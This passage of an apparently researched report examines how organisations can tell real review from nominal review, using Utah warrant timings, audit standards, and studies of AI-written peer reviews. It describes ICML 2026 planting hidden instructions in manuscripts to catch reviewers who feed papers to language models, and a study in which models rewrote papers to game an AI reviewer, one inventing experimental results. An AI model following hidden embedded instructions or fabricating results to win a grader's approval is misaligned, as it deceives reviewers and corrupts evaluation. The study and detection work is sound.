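| Approvals and rejections per reviewer | Verdicts that never vary | The reviewer may have received only good work |

The log should also record whether the reviewer had seen the work before, since this is the most common innocent reason for a fast approval. Review time is weak evidence if the reviewer is an AI system, which can read a long report in seconds. The files it loaded and the commands it ran are more useful, since Bai and colleagues' AI reviewer agreed with human experts far less often when it could not run code.

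An organisation can use these records to check whether reviewers had time to read the work, whether they put more effort into longer and more difficult work, and whether reviewers of similar work behave differently. A study of search warrants shows how informative these checks are.

### Search warrants in Utah

A police officer in Utah who wants to search a home or a phone writes an affidavit, a sworn statement of the facts. A judge then decides whether it establishes probable cause, roughly a reasonable basis for believing the search will find evidence of a crime. The target of the search doesn't know about the application and cannot argue against it.

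These decisions resemble research conclusions because they are seldom checked against a known answer. Judges rarely learn whether a search found anything. Defendants can ask a court to exclude the evidence, but in an older study of 7,500 criminal cases in three other states, they succeeded in only 0.69% of cases. Judges also disagree about the standard. In a 1982 survey, 166 judges' estimates of the certainty that probable cause requires ranged from 10% to 90%.

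Utah's electronic warrant system records, to the second, when a judge first opens an affidavit and when the judge decides. De Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley (2025), in *Unwarranted Warrants?*, used these times to study 33,465 reviews by nearly 120 judges between March 2017 and January 2020. The median review took 3 minutes and 3 seconds. Approvals took 2:50 and denials 6:54, and the judges finished 3,684 reviews, or 11%, within a minute. They approved 93% of applications at the first attempt and 98% eventually, excluding those that officers withdrew.

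### Was there time to read it?

The median approved affidavit had 979 words and the median approval time was 2 minutes 50 seconds, which works out to about 346 words a minute. Adults read non-fiction at about 238 words a minute, according to a meta-analysis of 190 studies, and at that pace 979 words take a little over four minutes. The shorter approval time could mean that the typical judge did not read the typical affidavit, but it does not prove this.

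The figure of 346 proves much less than that, because lawyers probably read legal documents faster than the average adult and not every word of an affidavit matters. About 188 words are standard text from a form, and more describe the officer's training. When de Figueiredo and colleagues used a language model to pick out the factual allegations, the median fell to 465 words. A judge could read those at an ordinary pace in just under two minutes and have 53 seconds left to decide and issue the warrant.

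The two medians may also come from different affidavits. A judge who spent 2:50 on every affidavit, whatever its length, would produce the same 346 as a judge who read each one steadily from beginning to end.

Judges and academics who saw early results suggested other innocent explanations, and the study tested several of them:

- Many warrants are for blood tests of suspected drunk drivers, and these affidavits are short and nearly identical. Without them, the median approval time rises from 2:50 to 3:11.
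- Some affidavits are resubmissions, so the judge only has to check whether the officer has fixed the problem. Counting first submissions alone gives 2:53.
- Officers sometimes submit near-copies for several suspects in one case. Without affidavits that closely resemble another in the data, the median falls to 2:38, apparently because the affidavits with near-copies tend to be longer.

None of these explains the short times. (The last check is a little uncertain, because the worked example in the de Figueiredo and colleagues appendix gives a similarity of 0.9 for two sentences that score 0.82 under its own formula. The cut-offs may therefore have been looser or stricter than they appear.)

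Single reviews are better evidence than medians. One judge took 46 seconds to approve a no-knock, night-time search whose dense factual justification ran to nearly 2,700 words. Reading all of it in that time would require a speed of about 3,500 words a minute. The study also looked at 1,863 approvals that took a minute or less, excluding drunk-driving cases and resubmissions. Their affidavits had a median length of 1,008 words, about the same as the others, so short affidavits don't explain the speed. About half had a near-copy somewhere in the data, which might excuse some of the haste if the same judge had just read the copy.

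De Figueiredo and colleagues read forty of these one-minute approvals. In some, a short affidavit or a long account of the officer's career made the speed reasonable. Other warrants had faults that a reader should have noticed. A judge took 39 seconds to approve a warrant to seize "a rose gold iPhone with a clear case and broken screen protector". The warrant didn't specify the phone's owner or location, so read literally, it covered any phone of that description.

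The recorded time is usually longer than the reading time, because the clock keeps running while the reviewer does other things, such as answering the telephone. Short times are therefore more informative than long ones. An organisation can set a minimum time for each report by dividing the number of words a reviewer could not responsibly skip by a high estimate of reading speed. If 3,000 of the 6,000 words in the report on feature 4217 are essential, then even at 650 words a minute a reviewer needs 4 minutes and 37 seconds. A manager would have reason to question an approval after three minutes, but could conclude almost nothing from one after twenty.

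Above that minimum, nobody knows how long a review needs to take. De Figueiredo and colleagues acknowledge that their study had no true baseline for how long a judge should take or how many applications deserved approval.

### Does effort rise with length and difficulty?

Comparing a reviewer's times on easy and hard items partly makes up for not knowing how long a review should take. A long, difficult item should usually take longer than a short, simple one, so a reviewer who spends ten minutes on every item is probably not responding to the content.

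In Utah, the linear correlation between an affidavit's length and the time judges spent on it was 0.069, which means that length accounted for about half of one per cent of the variation in time. The correlation was 0.066 when counting only the factual passages. In UConn Today's *UConn Study of Warrant Reviews Exposes Need for Reform*, De Figueiredo said the weak correlation "suggests they are only doing a perfunctory reading".

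The correlation is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because a few reports left open can distort it. If a reviewer spends exactly ten minutes per thousand words on ten reports of 1,000 to 10,000 words, the correlation is 1. If the reviewer leaves the shortest report open overnight, so that it is logged at 900 minutes instead of 10, the correlation drops to −0.44, although the reviewer read everything the same way. A rank correlation, which uses only the order of the times, would still be 0.45. The Utah data contain many such cases. Even after the study dropped the most extreme reviews, the longest remaining approval lasted 43 hours.

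Medians are less affected by this problem, and they look quite different across types of crime. The table covers the warrants that an algorithm could assign to a single category, and its last column is length divided by time.

| Type of crime | Median length (words) | Median approval time | Words per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicle | 659 | 1:58 | 335 |
| Drugs (31 warrants) | 852 | 2:08 | 399 |
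| Property | 1,149 | 3:22 | 341 |
| Violence | 1,190 | 3:17 | 362 |
| Other | 1,403 | 3:25 | 411 |
| Vice and morals | 1,416 | 3:49 | 371 |

The longest affidavits are about twice as long as the shortest, and judges spent about twice as long on them. De Figueiredo and colleagues draw a less favourable conclusion from the same figures, because affidavits in the "other" group are some 250 words longer than those about property crime but took only three seconds more to review. Both readings are fair, but the types also differ in difficulty, so the table cannot separate the effect of length from that of subject. Still, the figures do not fit well with the idea that judges ignored an affidavit's length.

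The study's regressions support the same conclusion. Holding constant other recorded factors, including the type of warrant, the district, the time of day and the judge's background, each extra word was associated with about a tenth of a second more review time, and the relationship was statistically significant. This is compatible with the tiny correlation because the regression measures how steeply review time rises with length on average, while the correlation measures how closely individual reviews follow that average. In Utah, individual reviews were scattered very widely around it.

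A tenth of a second per word is one minute for every 600 words, about the speed at which people scan a page for a particular term. So judges spent more time on longer affidavits, but on average not enough to read the extra words carefully. If those words were mostly routine, not reading them carefully may have been sensible.

Denials took more than twice as long as approvals, even though a judge can stop at the first missing element when denying but must find every element present to approve. De Figueiredo and colleagues infer that judges open an affidavit expecting to approve it, and finish quickly if everything looks normal. Some of the extra time must have been spent writing the reason for the denial, which the system requires before it stops timing the review. Even so, the judges seem to have slowed down when something looked wrong, which a purely nominal reviewer would have no reason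 to do.

Word count is a poor measure of how hard a research report is to review, because a one-page report can make a sweeping claim. An organisation could instead group reports by how much they claim, then compare each reviewer's median review time, files opened and questions sent across the groups. If these figures are the same for modest and sweeping claims, someone should ask the reviewer why.

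### Do reviewers of similar work differ?

Most of the Utah judges had a median approval time of between two and four minutes, but twenty had a median of two minutes or less, and a few had a median of about one minute. In the most extreme cases, a judge took nine or ten times as long as the fastest colleague in the same district. Approval rates also varied within districts, with some judges approving nearly everything while colleagues approved less than 80%.

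Such gaps suggest that the verdict depends partly on who reviews the work. De Figueiredo and colleagues take them as evidence that the average judge is not rubber-stamping, since judges who all approved everything would have the same approval rate. They worry more about the judges who never refuse, because most judges find at least 4–5% of applications unfit for approval.

An unbroken run of approvals is more worrying the longer it is. If a careful reviewer would reject 5% of the work, the chance of approving 30 items in a row is 0.95 to the power of 30, or about 21%. For 100 items it is about 0.6%. A manager therefore need not worry if a new reviewer approves the first 30 items, but should look into a run of 100.

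This calculation assumes that every reviewer receives work of similar quality, which is doubtful in Utah. Judges review warrants in shifts, and several officers said they held applications back until a more favourable judge was on duty. The state also did not keep the text of denied applications, which would have named the judge, so the study had to infer the judge from the pattern of shifts. The pattern was too unclear to use in two of the eight districts. An organisation can avoid both problems by assigning reports to reviewers at random and recording who reviewed each one.

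Differences in speed are also hard to interpret. After controlling for other factors, judges who had worked as criminal defence lawyers were more than two minutes faster than the others, although one would not expect them to be especially trusting of the police. De Figueiredo and colleagues suggest that these judges may have learned where affidavits usually go wrong, which would make their speed a sign of skill. They also suggest that the politicians who appoint Utah's judges may choose unusually conservative ones from that background, in which case the speed might be a sign of indifference. A reader cannot tell from a log of times which explanation is right. Comparing reviewers will also not reveal carelessness if everyone in the organisation is equally careless.

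### The reply from Utah's courts

The Utah Judiciary rejected the study's conclusions in April 2026. In a statement that appears in KSL NewsRadio's *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions* (2026), it said that it had pointed out methodological problems and inaccuracies in the data almost a year before the study's publication, and that the researchers chose not to make the corrections it suggested. It added that judges spend an average of about 12 minutes on each warrant, according to the courts' own data.

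The figures of twelve and three minutes do not necessarily contradict each other, because the study's figure is a median, the time that half of the reviews did not exceed. KSL NewsRadio calls it an average, which usually refers to the mean, the total time divided by the number of reviews. If nine reviews take 3 minutes each and a tenth takes 93, the median is 3 minutes and the mean is 12.

The Utah times are skewed in this way. No review can take less than zero seconds, but a forgotten one can stay open for weeks, and the longest in the log lasted about 126 days. The study's mean for all reviews was 22 minutes 45 seconds. Removing 17 reviews that had lasted more than 60 hours reduced it to 9 minutes 3 seconds. Those 17 were about one review in 2,000 but made up roughly 60% of all the recorded time. The median hardly depends on them. The courts' mean of 12 minutes is therefore compatible with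 a median of three minutes, and it does not show that the typical review is longer than the study reports.

The statement also complains of inaccurate data but, as quoted by KSL NewsRadio, does not identify the errors or explain how the courts measured their 12 minutes. The study itself describes one possible error. Some judges reported that the software had logged them out mid-review, and if the clock restarted when they logged back in, the recorded times would be too short. De Figueiredo and colleagues found no sign of this, but they acknowledge that their version of the data would probably not have shown it.

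Some evidence for short review times comes from observers rather than software. In a study published in 1985, observers watched 84 warrant proceedings in person and found a median of 2 minutes and 12 seconds. The proceedings took place in other cities and decades earlier, so the study cannot settle what happened in Utah, but it makes a median of three minutes there easier to believe.

An organisation that publishes review times should give the median, the fastest tenth and the share of reviews below the minimum reading time. A few people leaving the review window open can raise the mean and make reviews look more thorough than they were.

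### Answers that are too uniform

Many organisations ask reviewers to fill in a form as well as give a verdict, and the answers can also provide evidence of how carefully they reviewed. Survey researchers have long dealt with people who tick boxes without reading the questions, which they call careless responding. They look for very short response times, long runs of the same answer, and answers that contradict each other.

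Suppose a form has twelve statements about a report, each rated from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree), and a reviewer has given twelve fours to each of the last forty reports. These ratings might be honest if the reports were all fairly good and every statement was favourable. They would be much harder to explain if the form contained both "The controls are adequate" and "An important control is missing", because a reviewer who agrees with both has probably not read them. The designer of a form should therefore include some statements that a satisfied reviewer would reject. The answers should also be compared with the rest of the log, which might show that a reviewer who agreed with "I reran the main analysis" never opened the code.

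Both signs can have innocent causes. People misread negative statements, and a reviewer may give similar answers because an author submits similar work. The signs are also useful only against reviewers who don't try to hide their carelessness. Someone who alternates threes and fours at random will not produce a long run, although contradictory answers may still reveal the carelessness. A reviewer can also fill in the form carefully without having paid any attention to the research.

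### What a high approval rate can mean

An approval rate of 98% does not by itself show that reviewers approve everything, because the rate also depends on the quality of the submissions. If 2% of submissions are faulty, a perfect reviewer will approve 98% of all submissions, and a nominal reviewer who approves everything will approve 100%. In a batch of 50, the two would differ by one rejection.

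Real review can itself raise the approval rate. Police officers who expect a judge to scrutinize their applications will tend to submit only those that are likely to pass, because they don't want to waste time on ones the judge will refuse. Similarly, researchers who know that a reviewer always asks for a comparison with random features will run it before submitting, so the reviewer will have less to reject. A newcomer who saw only the approval rate might conclude that the reviewer was unnecessary.

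The final approval rate also does not show how much work improved during review. In Utah, about 10% of applications were denied by the judge or withdrawn by the officer at the first attempt, but officers later resubmitted most of these and obtained approval. A research reviewer who sends every report back for a missing control and approves the second version will have a final approval rate of 100%, and may be the best reviewer in the organisation. The log should therefore include first-round verdicts and requested changes.

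An approval rate becomes much more informative when someone has an independent estimate of how many submissions are faulty. Rejections can account for at most as many faulty items as there are rejections, so:

share of all submissions that are faulty but approved ≥ share that are faulty − share rejected

If 2% of submissions are faulty and the reviewer rejects 2%, it is possible that no faulty work was approved, and there is no cause for alarm. If 30% are faulty and the reviewer rejects 2%, at least 28% of all submissions were faulty and approved. The faulty share may be even higher for AI-written research, because 84% of the papers in the study by Lee and colleagues failed at least one integrity question. Not every such failure justifies rejection, but a reviewer who approved 98% of papers like these at the first attempt would need to explain why.

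De Figueiredo and colleagues had no such estimate for the whole of Utah, so they read 231 randomly chosen approvals. They found several with very weak grounds for probable cause. In one, officers had found a stolen gun under a car seat, and the judge let them take DNA samples from two people although nothing in the affidavit explained why DNA was needed. The study gives no error rate, and its sample could not include good applications that judges had wrongly refused. They conclude that judges probably stop the worst applications but miss subtler faults, which seems reasonable given the evidence. In this report's terms, many of the reviews were real for glaring faults but nominal or inadequate for subtler ones.

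### Why time is easy to fake

A reviewer can produce a respectable log without reading the report, by leaving it open for a while before approving it. Opening every file takes a few seconds more, and a short script can do both. De Figueiredo and colleagues similarly advise against imposing a minimum review time on judges, because officers would certainly wait longer for their warrants but the judges might not read any more. The researchers prefer random audits, in which a judge's colleagues go over the judge's decisions.

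Reviewers can game approval rates too. If managers become suspicious of anyone who approves more than 95% of reports, a nominal reviewer can reject one in twenty without reading it, which harms the people who wrote the rejected reports. Most traces of review are therefore more trustworthy if the organisation collected them before reviewers knew they would be judged on them.

Some records of a review are harder to fake than a long review time, which a reviewer can produce just by waiting. A reviewer more or less has to run the code to log a rerun on a clean machine with figures that differ slightly from the author's. A reviewer who asks for the fifty answers behind a particular percentage has to know that the percentage depends on them.

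Misleading records can also be unintentional. The judges who heard about the Utah results were shocked that any review took less than a minute, and de Figueiredo and colleagues suspect that nearly all of them overestimate how long they spend. A manager who asks reviewers how carefully they read may get a sincere answer that doesn't match the log. Showing reviewers their own times, privately and before anyone draws conclusions from them, would at least let honest reviewers notice the discrepancy.

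## Judging what the reviewer wrote

A reviewer can open every file without thinking about any of them, so the written review needs examining as well as the log. Here are two invented reviews of the report on feature 4217, which claimed that the feature represents intent to deceive and that monitoring it would reveal deception in use. The first is fluent:

> This is a timely and well-structured investigation of an important question. The combination of correlational and causal evidence is a particular strength, and the separation between deceptive and honest transcripts is impressive. The discussion of limitations could go deeper, and it would be useful to know how sensitive the results are to the choice of settings. Future work might consider additional models. Overall, the evidence convincingly supports the conclusion. I recommend approval.

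The second is less polished:

> I read 40 of the deceptive transcripts. In 31 of them, the feature first fires on the word "conceal" in the instruction, before the model answers. So I recomputed the rates on the answers alone and got 71% against 9%, which means the instruction doesn't fully explain the difference. I also checked role-play, and the feature fired in only 4 of 30 stories with a lying character. I did not try a random network. I approve the claim that the feature is "active when the model is told to mislead a customer", but not the claim about monitoring. I would have refused both if the two rates on the answers had been within ten points of each other.

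The first reviewer could have written every sentence after reading only the summary. The second reviewer skipped the random network, but anyone can check the rest of the review in an hour.

### Signs of scrutiny in the text

The easiest sign to look for is a comment that fits only this work. "Future work might consider additional models" would suit almost any report, but the remark about "conceal" would make no sense in a review of another experiment. To test a batch of reviews, a manager could take ten, remove the titles and anything that repeats the reports' summaries, and ask a colleague to match each review to its report. Someone guessing at random gets one right on average and has about a 2% chance of getting four or more. If the colleague does no better than chance, the reviews are probably generic. A good score shows that the comments concern the right reports, but they could still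 be trivial.

Details that the reviewer could have found only in the data or code are stronger evidence of real review. The reviewer of the report on feature 4217 wrote that the feature fires on "conceal" in 31 of 40 transcripts. That figure is not in the report, so the reviewer must have read the transcripts, heard it from someone who had, or made it up. Checking the transcripts shows whether it is true. A page number is much weaker evidence, because a reviewer can find one by skimming.

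A review should also name an alternative explanation and give the reason for rejecting it. "There may be confounding factors" does neither. The second reviewer named role-play as an alternative, said what that explanation predicted, and reported the result. The reason matters more than the name, because someone who knows the field can list the usual alternatives without reading the report.

Finally, the reviewer can state a condition for refusal. It has to be one that might really have occurred. "I would have refused if the data were fabricated" is true of nearly everyone and commits the reviewer to nothing, while "within ten points" describes a result that the reviewer could easily have found. A condition written after the check is weaker evidence, since anyone can invent one that the work happens to meet. (Questioning the reviewer in person can show whether they understand the condition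 they wrote.)

Length is a poor substitute for any of these. If Clara's whole review of the refusal experiment had been "I read fifty of the answers and they are fluent", it would still have been more informative than the first review above. A list of criticisms is not much better, because a reviewer can ask for more baselines in every report and approve every report anyway. Some careful people write "fine" and keep their notes to themselves, so a missing sign is a reason to ask for the notes rather than proof that the review was nominal.

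### Why auditors do not rely on a signature

Financial auditors often have to judge whether somebody else's review worked. Many companies rely on management review controls, in which a manager compares recorded figures with expected ones, investigates large differences, and then signs. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US public companies, warned in its *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013) that confirming that the manager signed "provides little or no evidence by itself" that the control is effective. The alert followed inspections of 309 audits. In 46 of them, the audit firm lacked sufficient evidence for its opinion on the client's controls.

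Auditors are supposed to ask two things instead. One is whether the review, done as intended by a competent person, could catch an error big enough to matter. Suppose a branch spends $5 million a year on wages and its controller investigates only differences of more than 10%. An error of $400,000 is 8%, so the controller will let it through however carefully he works. The alert also advises checking how aggregated the figures are, because comparing revenue by product line usually reveals more than comparing total revenue. Similarly, a research reviewer who sees only the average over 200 transcripts can't notice that most of an effect comes from one wording of the instruction.

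The auditor also checks whether the review happened as designed. In the alert's example, controllers at four branches compare expenses with the previous year and the forecast, and discuss the differences with the chief financial officer. For some of these reviews, the auditor obtains the information the controller used, repeats the analysis, and compares the differences that needed investigating with those the controller identified. The auditor also sits in on some of the meetings or reads summaries of them, and checks what the company corrected as a result.

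PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the current standard for audits of internal control, lists the methods as inquiry, observation, inspection of documents and re-performance of the control. It notes that auditors generally need less evidence to conclude that a control is failing than that it works. The 2013 alert also warns auditors not to infer that a control is effective just because they found no errors in the accounts, the same mistake a manager makes by relying on a low escape rate.

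Before an audit firm issues its report, a reviewer from outside the audit team, usually another partner, evaluates the team's significant judgements. The PCAOB's *AS 1220* requires a record of this review that lets an experienced auditor with no connection to the audit understand what the reviewer did. The record must identify the reviewer, the documents reviewed, and either the date of approval or the reasons for withholding approval. An AI laboratory could adopt almost the same rule by requiring a record that lets a researcher from another team tell which checks the reviewer made.

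Good records do not guarantee good reviews, though. In *Inspection Observations Related to Engagement Quality Reviews* (2023), PCAOB staff reported that 82% of the comment forms they had sent to firms about faults in these second reviews concerned reviewers who missed deficiencies that inspectors later found, while only 6% concerned poor documentation. The inspectors did not choose a representative sample of audits, and a reviewer who misses something may still have tried hard. But the figures suggest that most of the faults lay in the reviewing itself and that better paperwork would not have fixed them. In one enforcement case from June 2023, a reviewer had approved several audit reports without properly evaluating the team's judgements, including its response to fraud risks. In another, the firm lacked adequate procedures to keep partners' workloads manageable enough for them to review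 properly.

### AI-written reviews at ICLR 2026

Writing a plausible review used to require at least some time with the work. Language models can now write one in seconds, and many reviewers use them. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) studied all 75,800 reviews of the 19,490 papers under review at ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference that permits reviewers to use language models. They used labels from Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text, which classified 15,899 of the reviews (21%) as fully AI-generated.

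To check Pangram's labels, Baumann and colleagues searched 159,775 comments by authors for complaints that a particular review was AI-written. They found 58. Pangram had labelled 50 of these reviews fully AI-generated, two fully human and six in between. If the complaints were unrelated to the labels, about 12 of the 58 reviews would have been labelled fully AI-generated. In complaints about the 50 reviews with that label, authors often gave concrete evidence, such as a review's citations to papers that do not exist, and in one case the reviewer admitted using ChatGPT. The other eight complaints were vague.

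This supports the labels, but mainly for blatant cases. The 50 reviews are about 0.3% of those that Pangram labelled AI-generated, and authors presumably complained about the most obvious ones. The comparison may also not be fully independent, because Pangram's labels are available online and some authors could have looked up a review before accusing its writer.

Baumann and colleagues then asked whether AI-written reviews resemble one another more than other reviews do. They converted each review into a list of numbers representing its wording and meaning, and computed the similarity between reviews of different papers. The average was 0.486 for pairs of AI-written reviews and 0.467 for pairs of other reviews, a statistically significant but small gap. If both sets of similarities follow a normal distribution, a random AI-written pair is more alike than a random other pair about 58% of the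 time, where 50% would mean no difference. The gap widened slightly when the researchers kept only the sections on weaknesses and questions, and roughly halved when they compared reviews of similar length.

Baumann and colleagues had two models review 60 papers with a fixed prompt, and the resulting reviews were much more alike than the AI-labelled reviews that people submitted to ICLR. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in 21.7% of one model's reviews. In the AI-labelled ICLR reviews, the most common phrase, "this paper addresses the problem of", appeared in only 0.8%, and human reviewers used it nearly as often. An organisation therefore can't expect to catch delegated reviews with a list of stock phrases.

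The scores may be more informative. Baumann and colleagues measured how well a paper's average score predicted whether ICLR accepted it. Each figure below is the chance that a random accepted paper had a higher average score than a random rejected one, with ties counting as half.

| Papers compared | Human scores | AI scores | All scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one human and one AI review (8,015 papers) | 0.822 | 0.710 | 0.884 |
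| At least two of each (1,850 papers) | 0.798 | 0.751 | 0.879 |

The human scores predict the conference's decisions better in both rows, which Baumann and colleagues regard as a practical drawback of AI reviewing. However, the gap is less than half as large in the second row. Papers at ICLR had about four reviews each, and on average fewer than one was AI-written, so the AI average in the first row must often rest on a single noisy score. The people who made the decisions had also read the reviews. If they gave less weight to reviews that looked AI-written, the AI scores would predict badly even if they were good assessments. And since nobody knows which papers deserved acceptance, the table cannot show which scores were right.

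### Hidden text at ICML 2026

In 2026, ICML, another large machine-learning conference, let authors choose whether their reviewers could use a language model for limited purposes or not at all. To test whether reviewers under the stricter policy kept to it, the organisers hid instructions in the submitted manuscripts. A person reading the page would not normally notice these instructions, but a language model given the file would read them and, if it followed them, leave a recognisable mark in the review.

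*On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, the organisers' own account (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026), reports that ICML rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, because reciprocal reviewers among their authors had broken the rules. Reciprocal reviewers review in return for having their own papers considered. The number of reviewers who broke the rules is 398 in one version of the post and 506 in another. According to Baumann and colleagues, the organisers flagged about 1% of all reviews.

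An important advantage of this method over a detector is that the organisers know its error rate without making assumptions about how people write, because they drew the phrases at random themselves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the hidden instruction in each manuscript asks for a phrase drawn from a list of 1,000. An honest reviewer who happens to use one phrase from the list has a 1 in 1,000 chance of using the one drawn for that paper, so the organisers would wrongly accuse about 20 of 20,000 such reviewers. If the instruction asks for two phrases from separate lists of 1,000, and every honest reviewer happens to use one from each, the chance falls to one in a million and the expected number of false accusations to 0.02.

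The method misses a lot, because a reviewer who notices the phrase can delete it and one who rewrites the model's answer will probably remove it. The 1% is therefore better read as a minimum. Hidden text also becomes less useful as more people hear about it. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* reports that an author found hidden text in the copy of her own paper that another conference, NeurIPS, had prepared for review. In the same article, a researcher, Atito, calls the prompts a "poor mechanism" that leaves the larger problems of peer review unsolved, while Nihar Shah, who led the ICML effort, considers them viable.

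Both have a point. The prompts showed that hundreds of reviewers had broken a promise, which is useful to know about a reviewer. But Anna, who approved the refusal experiment after reading only its summary, would have passed this test because she wrote her nominal review herself.

### Less about data and methods

In *More Versus Better*, Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026), who edit the management journal Organization Science, analysed 6,957 submissions and 10,389 reviews from 2021 onwards. They too used Pangram's detector, and they thank the company for research credits and technical support. Their summary, Organization Science's *More Versus Better, Part III*, reports that more than 30% of reviews show some AI involvement, and that these reviews are harder to read and focus more on theory and less on data and methods.

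That shift makes reviews less useful to anyone who wants to know whether the evidence supports a conclusion. Theory is also the topic a model can most easily discuss from the manuscript alone. But the shift is moderate. The editors found that no topic's share of the text differed by more than about six percentage points between reviews that were less than 30% AI-written and reviews that were more than 70% AI-written. The comparison also can't show that AI use caused the shift, because reviewers who already had little to say about methods may be more likely to use a language model.

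Even a moderate shift in what reviewers discuss is worth watching for inside an organisation, because it takes little effort to measure. Someone could label each sentence in twenty reviews as being about data, methods, interpretation or presentation. If a reviewer spent half of each review on data last year and a tenth this year, the manager should find out why, regardless of a detector's result for the text.

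### What AI-text detectors can settle

Detectors have improved, but their accuracy depends heavily on the reviews used to test them. *Are we still able to recognize pearls?* (Văduva, Oprea and Bâra, 2026) presents a detector that scores each review on eight markers, including repetition and the absence of personal remarks. It classified 99.61% of test reviews correctly and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.23% of human reviews. The result is more impressive because half of the AI-written reviews in the data came from models prompted to disguise their style.

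But all the human reviews date from 2016 and 2017. None of those reviewers had polished a review with a chatbot or picked up a chatbot's habits from reading its text, so the false-alarm rate for present-day reviewers could be higher. Suppose 20 of an organisation's 1,000 reviews are AI-written against its rules. With a false-alarm rate of 0.23%, about 90% of the reviews the detector flagged would be AI-written, but with a rate of 3%, only about 40% would be. The evidence for Pangram's detector has a similar gap. Baumann and colleagues cite work that found almost no false alarms on reviews from ICLR 2022, but those reviews also predate ChatGPT.

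Other detectors have mistaken AI-written reviews for human ones, in one study of biomedical reviews 82.8% of the time, according to Văduva and colleagues. They also cite work suggesting that detectors are more reliable for estimating how much AI-written text a large collection contains than for judging a single review. This is a good reason to use a detector's result on one person's review only to start a conversation with the reviewer.

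### AI-assisted reviews can be real

Even a perfect detector would identify only whether a person or a language model wrote the words. Clara might find a fault in an experiment, dictate her notes and have a language model turn them into paragraphs. The detector would flag her real review and pass one from a person who wrote "convincing" without reading the paper. Baumann and colleagues accept this distinction. They object to AI systems replacing human judgement in acceptance decisions, but they do not ask for a general ban on AI assistance.

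There is also evidence that AI reviews contain useful criticism. At AAAI 2026, another AI conference, the organisers supplied AI-written reviews alongside human ones. Baumann and colleagues report that participants in a large survey preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria, including finding technical errors and raising points the participants had not considered. But participants also thought the AI reviews were more likely to exaggerate minor problems and make technical errors. A reviewer who checks each point in an AI review against the data may well do a better review than one who works alone.

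A reviewer might check nothing and pass on an AI system's verdict. The person's review is then nominal, even if the AI system's is good. The AI system's review might still be real, particularly if it ran the code, as Bai and colleagues' system did. But it may also reward changes that don't improve the research. Baumann and colleagues had language models rewrite 60 papers to please an AI reviewer, without running any new experiments, for about 25 cents per paper. Scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale. Most of the changes were stylistic, but one paper gained an extra experiment with invented results. The AI reviewers in this test were models released between September 2025 and March 2026 and saw only the papers, so a newer model with access to the data might be harder to fool.

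An organisation that allows AI assistance should therefore ask what the AI system did and what the person did. ICLR's 2026 policy, set out in its response to LLM-generated papers and reviews, requires reviewers to disclose that they used a language model and holds them responsible for its output. A reviewer of research conclusions could also attach the AI system's log and mark which of its findings they confirmed. Strict bans may make this harder by giving reviewers who would otherwise disclose their AI use a reason to hide it. *Fighting Fire with Fire*, an article that favours AI in peer review, calls such hidden use "shadow AI".

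### Making reviews specific without more scrutiny

If managers reward reviews that look specific, reviewers will produce them, and they can do so without much reading. Văduva and colleagues told the models that wrote their disguised reviews to cite particular pages, figures and equations, to admit uncertainty, and to use phrases such as "after reading this twice". The models had the papers' content, so the citations may well have been accurate, but even accurate citations would show only that a model processed the text. By contrast, the next person can expose a false count of transcripts by counting them.

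Thakkar and colleagues ran a randomised trial at ICLR 2025, covering more than 20,000 reviews, in which an AI system gave reviewers feedback on their reviews. Baumann and colleagues describe it as a good example of a randomised trial in this area. Of the reviewers who received feedback, 27% updated their reviews, so a fairly inexpensive intervention can get a sizeable minority to revise what they wrote.

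The 27% figure does not show how reviewers revised their reviews. Suppose two reviewers each write "the controls are insufficient" and the software prompts them to specify which controls. One goes back to the experiment and finds that nobody removed random features for comparison. The other adds "such as ablations and random baselines" from memory. Both updated reviews are more specific, but only the first reviewer looked at the work again. Longer reviews, or higher ratings from people who read only the reviews, would not show whether a reviewer had done so either.

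NeurIPS 2026 is running an experiment that may add to this. It randomly assigns reviewers to work unaided, with open-ended AI assistance or with structured assistance, and senior reviewers rate the reviews without knowing which group they came from. The ratings will show which reviews senior colleagues prefer. To find out whether assistance also made reviewers look harder, the organisers would need to count how many faults each group found in papers whose faults were already known. An organisation can do a rough version of this check by comparing a reviewer's first draft with the revised review. If the revision adds a correct fact from the data, the reviewer (or the reviewer's AI system) probably went back and looked.

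## Testing reviewers with planted errors and solved cases

Logs and written reviews are only indirect evidence of what a reviewer would do with faulty work. An organisation can get more direct evidence from a planted-error test, in which an organiser takes a report that seems sound, inserts an error that should change the verdict, sends the report through the normal queue and checks whether the reviewer notices.

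In the report on feature 4217, the organiser could make the comparison with random features unfair by editing it so that most of those features are inactive on the test questions. Before sending the report out, the organiser should write down what counts as finding the fault, such as a comment that the random features were less active. "The comparison could be stronger" would not count. Some reviewers should receive the unedited report, because a reviewer who objects to everything will also find most planted errors.

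The detection rate is the share of planted errors that the reviewer finds. It estimates the chance that this reviewer would find another error of the same kind under the same conditions. The estimate is rough when few errors are planted. A reviewer who finds 6 of 20 has a detection rate of 30%, but the true chance could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 54%.

The organiser can also use the rate to estimate how many genuine errors remain. If a reviewer with a detection rate of 30% reports 6 genuine errors, the work probably contained about 20, of which the reviewer missed 14. This assumes that the reviewer is as likely to find a genuine error as a planted one. If genuine errors are half as likely to be found, the work contained about 40 and the reviewer missed 34.

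### Three experiments at medical journals

In 1998, Godlee, Gale and Martyn introduced eight weaknesses into a paper that had been accepted for publication and sent it to 420 reviewers of a general medical journal. On average, the reviewers who replied found two of the eight. None found more than five, according to *The Peer Review Process*, a later survey of the field. The experimenters tested whether reviewers would find more errors if they had to sign their reviews or did not know who the authors were, but neither change helped.

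Another experiment from the same year is more relevant to research conclusions. In *Who Reviews the Reviewers?* (1998), Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues wrote a manuscript about a fictitious trial of a migraine treatment, put ten major and thirteen minor errors in it, and sent it to all 262 reviewers of the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. The 203 who replied missed about two thirds of the major errors, and 68% of them did not notice that the results did not support the conclusions.

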